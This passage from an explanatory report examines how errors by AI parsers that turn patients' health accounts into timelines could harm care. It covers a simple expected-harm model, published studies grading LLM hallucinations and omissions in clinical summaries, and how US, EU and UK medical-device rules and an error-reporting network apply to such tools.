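At a realistic error rate of 4%, a 16-event timeline contains an average of 0.64 errors, so each version would need about 260 timelines. If every timeline had three errors, about 55 would be enough, but participants might become suspicious and check more carefully than usual. Testing both rates would show whether people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

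Each clinician could review ten timelines, so about 26 clinicians per version would be enough at the realistic rate, or somewhat more because results from the same clinician tend to be similar. Each patient has only one history to check, so the patient half of the experiment would need more than 1,000 people across the four versions. The researchers would also have to tell each patient about the planted errors and replace the timeline with a correct one before any real appointment.

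## What a wrong event can do in care, and what clinical use demands

In HealthTale's error rate of about 4%, a wrong date for a divorce and a wrong diagnosis each count as one error. The wrong date might lead a clinician to ask an unnecessary question, while the wrong diagnosis could change a patient's treatment. To decide whether a parser is fit for use, a clinic has to know which errors the parser makes and what people or other software will do with its output.

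### Three errors in the lupus account

Suppose a parser makes three errors in the lupus patient's account. It dates the divorce to 2015, lists the mother's clot as the patient's own diagnosis, and marks the prednisone as Current even though the patient "came off it last spring".

The misdated divorce is the least serious error because no treatment depends on it, but it could still mislead someone. HealthTale draws a vertical line through the whole timeline at each life event so readers can see what else was happening at the time. One clinician interviewed for *HealthTale* called life events "precursors that a lot of clinicians aren't looking for". If the divorce appears just before the lupus diagnosis, a clinician might wonder whether stress set off the illness and spend part of the appointment on that.

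The clot matters far more. Lupus raises the risk of blood clots, and a lupus patient who has already had one may need long-term blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. Doctors also generally avoid prescribing contraceptives containing oestrogen to anyone who has had a clot. The false diagnosis could therefore lead to needless tests, a risky treatment or the loss of a contraceptive that suited her. Leaving the clot out would usually be less serious, but doctors consider clots in close relatives in some of these decisions.

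Emergency doctors treat such facts as important. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), reviewers checked AI summaries for omissions. The clinically relevant omissions they listed included one patient's previous pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and another's use of oestrogen.

The lost end date for prednisone could mislead a clinician about both past and current treatment. If she believes the patient still takes the drug, she may conclude that the joint pain persists despite treatment and prescribe something stronger. A routine question about current medicines would probably reveal the mistake.

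An end date that is too early could be more dangerous. Long courses of prednisone suppress the adrenal glands, which make a hormone the body needs during surgery or serious illness, and the glands can take months to recover. If the timeline showed prednisone ending in 2019, a clinician would have little reason to ask about recent use. Even the ambiguity in "last spring" could matter, because in October 2026 it could mean the patient has been off the drug for six months or for eighteen.

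### A simple risk model

An error harms a patient only if nobody catches it and someone acts on it. A clinic can estimate the harm to expect from one kind of error by multiplying four quantities:

expected harm = P(error) × P(unnoticed) × P(acted on) × severity

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened, so the third is the chance that someone acts on an unnoticed error. "Acting" includes failing to do something, such as not asking about a clot missing from the list.

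The next table uses invented numbers for a case where a clinic has filed the timeline in the patient's record and a doctor later reads it when she is not present. Severity runs from 0 (no effect) to 100 (death), and the last column gives the total for 1,000 timelines that mention such an event.

| Error | Chance of error | Goes unnoticed | Acted on | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
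| Divorce misdated | 10% | 90% | 1% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prednisone end date lost | 4% | 40% | 10% | 10 | 16 |
| Mother's clot listed as the patient's | 1% | 50% | 20% | 30 | 30 |

In this example, the parser misdates a divorce ten times as often as it records a relative's blood clot as the patient's, but the clot errors cause over 30 times as much expected harm.

One overall accuracy figure can therefore point a clinic to the wrong parser. Suppose two parsers each return 1,000 events and make only these three kinds of error, with the same chances and severities as above:

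| | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|
| Misdated life events | 36 | 15 |
| Lost end dates | 4 | 2 |
| Relatives' illnesses listed as the patient's | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 98% |
| Expected harm | 1.9 | 9.9 |

Parser B makes half as many errors as Parser A but causes about five times as much expected harm. A clinic that compared only their accuracy would choose Parser B.

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in this model for parsed accounts, and a small change in a guess can reverse a ranking. Expected harm also gives a rare death the same weight as many minor inconveniences if probability times severity is the same for both, so a clinic might reasonably set a separate limit on the chance of a severe outcome.

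### How studies grade harm

Most research on AI summaries measures only how often errors occur. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients from the model's errors.

The largest attempt to grade errors by consequence is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Asgari and all her co-authors worked at Tortus AI, a London company with a clinical product that generates notes. They ran 18 experiments, 17 with GPT-4, an early model by current standards, and one in which clinicians wrote the notes. The GPT-4 experiments each used a different prompt or workflow to produce notes from the same 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, except for one that used a different set of consultations.

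Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. They called unsupported text a hallucination, including fabrications and some misreadings of what was said. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
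|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission. But omissions were so much more common that they made up more than three-quarters of all major errors, so a developer who worked only on hallucinations would leave most major errors in place.

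The totals combine results from good and bad set-ups. One of the best produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. That is too few notes to show that major omissions are rare, because the share of notes containing one could still be as high as 11% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

The researchers then placed the major errors on a grid of likelihood against consequence, a method borrowed from medical device safety. Their consequence scale also depends on how many people an error affects, so an error that could kill one patient is "major" and one that could kill several is "catastrophic". This matters for parsers because many clinics may use the same one. A typist might confuse a mother with her daughter once, but a parser that tends to misread sentences about relatives would repeat the mistake in every clinic that used it.

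Williams and colleagues graded errors on a finer scale. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarise doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Only 33 of GPT-4's summaries and 10 of GPT-3.5's were free of errors. Both models are several generations old, so these rates are out of date, but the harm scores are still informative. An emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death).

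The average score was 0.57, but three of the 122 errors in the published breakdown scored 4 or more, the level for potential permanent harm. In one, which scored 6, the summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two were omissions, one of an emergency stroke alert and the other of an eye pressure measurement.

Unlike in the Tortus study, hallucinations had the lowest average score (0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies). The difference probably comes from the texts. Many of GPT-4's hallucinations filled gaps where the hospital had removed identifying details, and others were sensible follow-up advice that the doctor had not written down. The worst kind of error evidently depends on the material and the definitions.

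A single reviewer's harm score is also partly a guess about what happens next. The omission of the pulmonary embolism scored no higher than 3, for potential temporary harm, but that omission could be much more dangerous if the next doctor were about to prescribe oestrogen.

Ratings of whole documents are even less specific. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, AI-generated notes scored 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and physicians' notes scored 4.50. The difference suggests the physicians' notes were safer, but a developer can't tell from the scores which errors to fix.

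### What carries over to patients' accounts

The error rates from these studies do not apply to parsers. The models were old, they wrote notes and summaries of single medical visits instead of timelines, and they worked from doctors' notes or consultations in which a doctor asked the questions. Many of the hallucinations were also about plans for further care, which a list of past events mostly doesn't contain.

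The kinds of error in the Tortus study apply better to parsing patients' accounts. About 30% of the hallucinations reversed a clinically relevant fact, as a parser would if it turned "They never found anything on the scan" into an abnormal result. Another 10% invented a cause, as a parser would if it linked prednisone to lupus when the patient never said why they took it. And 35% of the major omissions concerned past illnesses, medicines, family history or social history, which make up much of a patient's account.

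Feeding parsed events into another model may add errors. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from each transcript and then write the note from that list. Compared with a structured prompt that produced the note directly, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and a current model might do better, but a second model that works only from a list can't recover what the first one left out.

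Both studies measured how often errors occurred and graded how much harm an error could do if it went uncorrected. They did not measure how often a clinician would miss an error or act on it, which depends largely on how a clinic uses the output.

### Three uses and what each demands

A clinic could use a parsed timeline as an aid to conversation, as part of the medical record or as input to other software. The next table shows the risk model applied to the mother's clot for each use. The numbers are again invented, with the chance of error fixed at 1% and severity at 30.

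| Use | Goes unnoticed | Acted on | Expected harm per 1,000 timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to conversation | 20% | 5% | 3 |
| Medical record | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| Input to other software | 95% | 80% | 228 |

The parser is equally accurate in all three rows, but its rate for this error would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7,600 for the third use to be no riskier than the first.

Smith and colleagues designed HealthTale as an aid to conversation, and the clinicians they interviewed said they could point to an event and ask the patient to elaborate. If the parser had recorded a mother's blood clot as the patient's own, the clinician might ask "When did you have the clot?" and the patient would explain that it was her mother's. This use therefore demands the least of a parser, as long as the patient is present and the clinician asks before acting.

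Clinicians told the *HealthTale* team that its timelines helped them judge whether a patient was likely to keep to a demanding treatment. A parser that dropped several appointments could make a diligent patient look careless, and that impression could affect the clinician's decisions without her ever mentioning it.

Smith and colleagues have not evaluated HealthTale in a full clinical setting. Their tests mainly covered how patients create timelines. Their industry partner is exploring whether to build the software into its products, which would allow tests in real appointments.

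An entry in the medical record lasts for years, and many of its readers will never meet the patient. A surgeon who finds "blood clot" among a patient's diagnoses may reasonably assume that another doctor confirmed it. Each event therefore needs a label showing that the patient reported it, a link to the patient's words, and the name of anyone who checked it. These details must stay with the event when someone copies it into a referral letter. A clinician should confirm diagnoses, medicines and allergies before they enter the record, and later readers need a way to correct them.

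Smith and colleagues suggest keeping patient timelines and medical records as complementary sources instead of merging them. This would also keep readers from trusting uncertain parser output as much as a doctor's note.

**Input to other software.** A triage program that decides how urgently a patient needs to be seen might read the Diagnosis and Medication entries before anyone has looked at them. The program can't recognize an odd entry or check it with the patient. Developers would have to measure the parser's errors separately for every field the program uses, on accounts from the kinds of patients it will serve. The program must also treat *Unspecified* as unknown, never as "no". A person should first confirm any value that could change the result.

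### Rules in the United States

In the United States, the main guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January. It explains when software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
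2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The guidance is not legally binding. It doesn't mention parsers for patients' accounts, so the second column of this table is an inference from the FDA's conditions and examples.

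| What the software does with the lupus account | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Arranges the events on a timeline and recommends nothing | Probably not a device |
| Gives a clinician a list of tests to consider, with the reasons | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Advises the patient whether to restart prednisone | Device |
| Alerts a nurse to a possible stroke | Device |

The third example is a device because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software, including some that patients use, but that software can still be a device. Adding advice for patients to a timeline tool could therefore change the tool's legal status, even if the parser stays the same.

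The stroke alert fails because the nurse would have too little time to review its basis. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act urgently. Its definition covers both following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a clinician might not ask about clots because the timeline lists none.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the input data, describing in plain language how the software works and how they tested it, and showing what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. Linking events to the patient's words and showing uncertainty would help with the last of these, but would not be enough on their own, because a link to the source of an event doesn't explain why the software recommends a test.

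The condition concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, so a product could meet it even if few clinicians ever opened the links, although the FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests. If a parser isn't a device, the FDA won't have reviewed its error rate before clinics start using it.

### Rules in Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, too, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. A program that only stores or transmits a patient's account would generally not be a device, but one that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally is, and it usually needs an assessment by an independent body. A parser could fall into either group, depending on what its maker says it is for.

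These rules may change. The European Commission proposed reforming the regulation in December 2025, and the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that covers many AI medical devices. These duties include risk management, automatic logging, accuracy and human oversight. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output.

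However, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in effect since 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's deadlines. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Until then, a parser that counts as a device must follow the device rules, but its maker doesn't have to meet the Act's specific requirements for human oversight.

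The United Kingdom has its own device regulations, which likewise depend on the maker's intended purpose. The guidance closest to covering parsers is for AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note. In April 2025, NHS England advised that software that only transcribes speech is unlikely to be a device, while software that uses generative AI to summarise speech probably is one. NHS England also expects clinicians to review the output before they act on it.

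A parser resembles a scribe that summarises, because it selects, rewords and classifies what the patient wrote. By that reasoning, the United Kingdom might treat a timeline tool as a medical device even if the United States did not. The comparison is weaker on human oversight, because a clinician reading a timeline has no memory of a consultation to check it against.

### Reporting errors after release

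Tests before release won't reveal every harmful error, so clinics also need somewhere to report the ones they find. ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, extended its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Health workers can report a wrong output whether it reached a patient or someone caught it first. ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and warn manufacturers, clinics and regulators if they identify a hazard.

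ECRI points out that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. It surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

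The survey was small and relied on respondents' own judgments, so 9% isn't an estimate of how often AI errors cause harm. The large share who were unsure may be more revealing, because people can't report an error they haven't recognised. Nor can anyone calculate an error rate from reports without knowing how many timelines clinics have produced.

A useful report of a parser error would include the patient's account, the wrong event, the model version and what the clinician did as a result. If a clinic had kept only the timeline, an investigator who found the mother's clot among the patient's diagnoses could not tell whether the parser or the patient had made the mistake.
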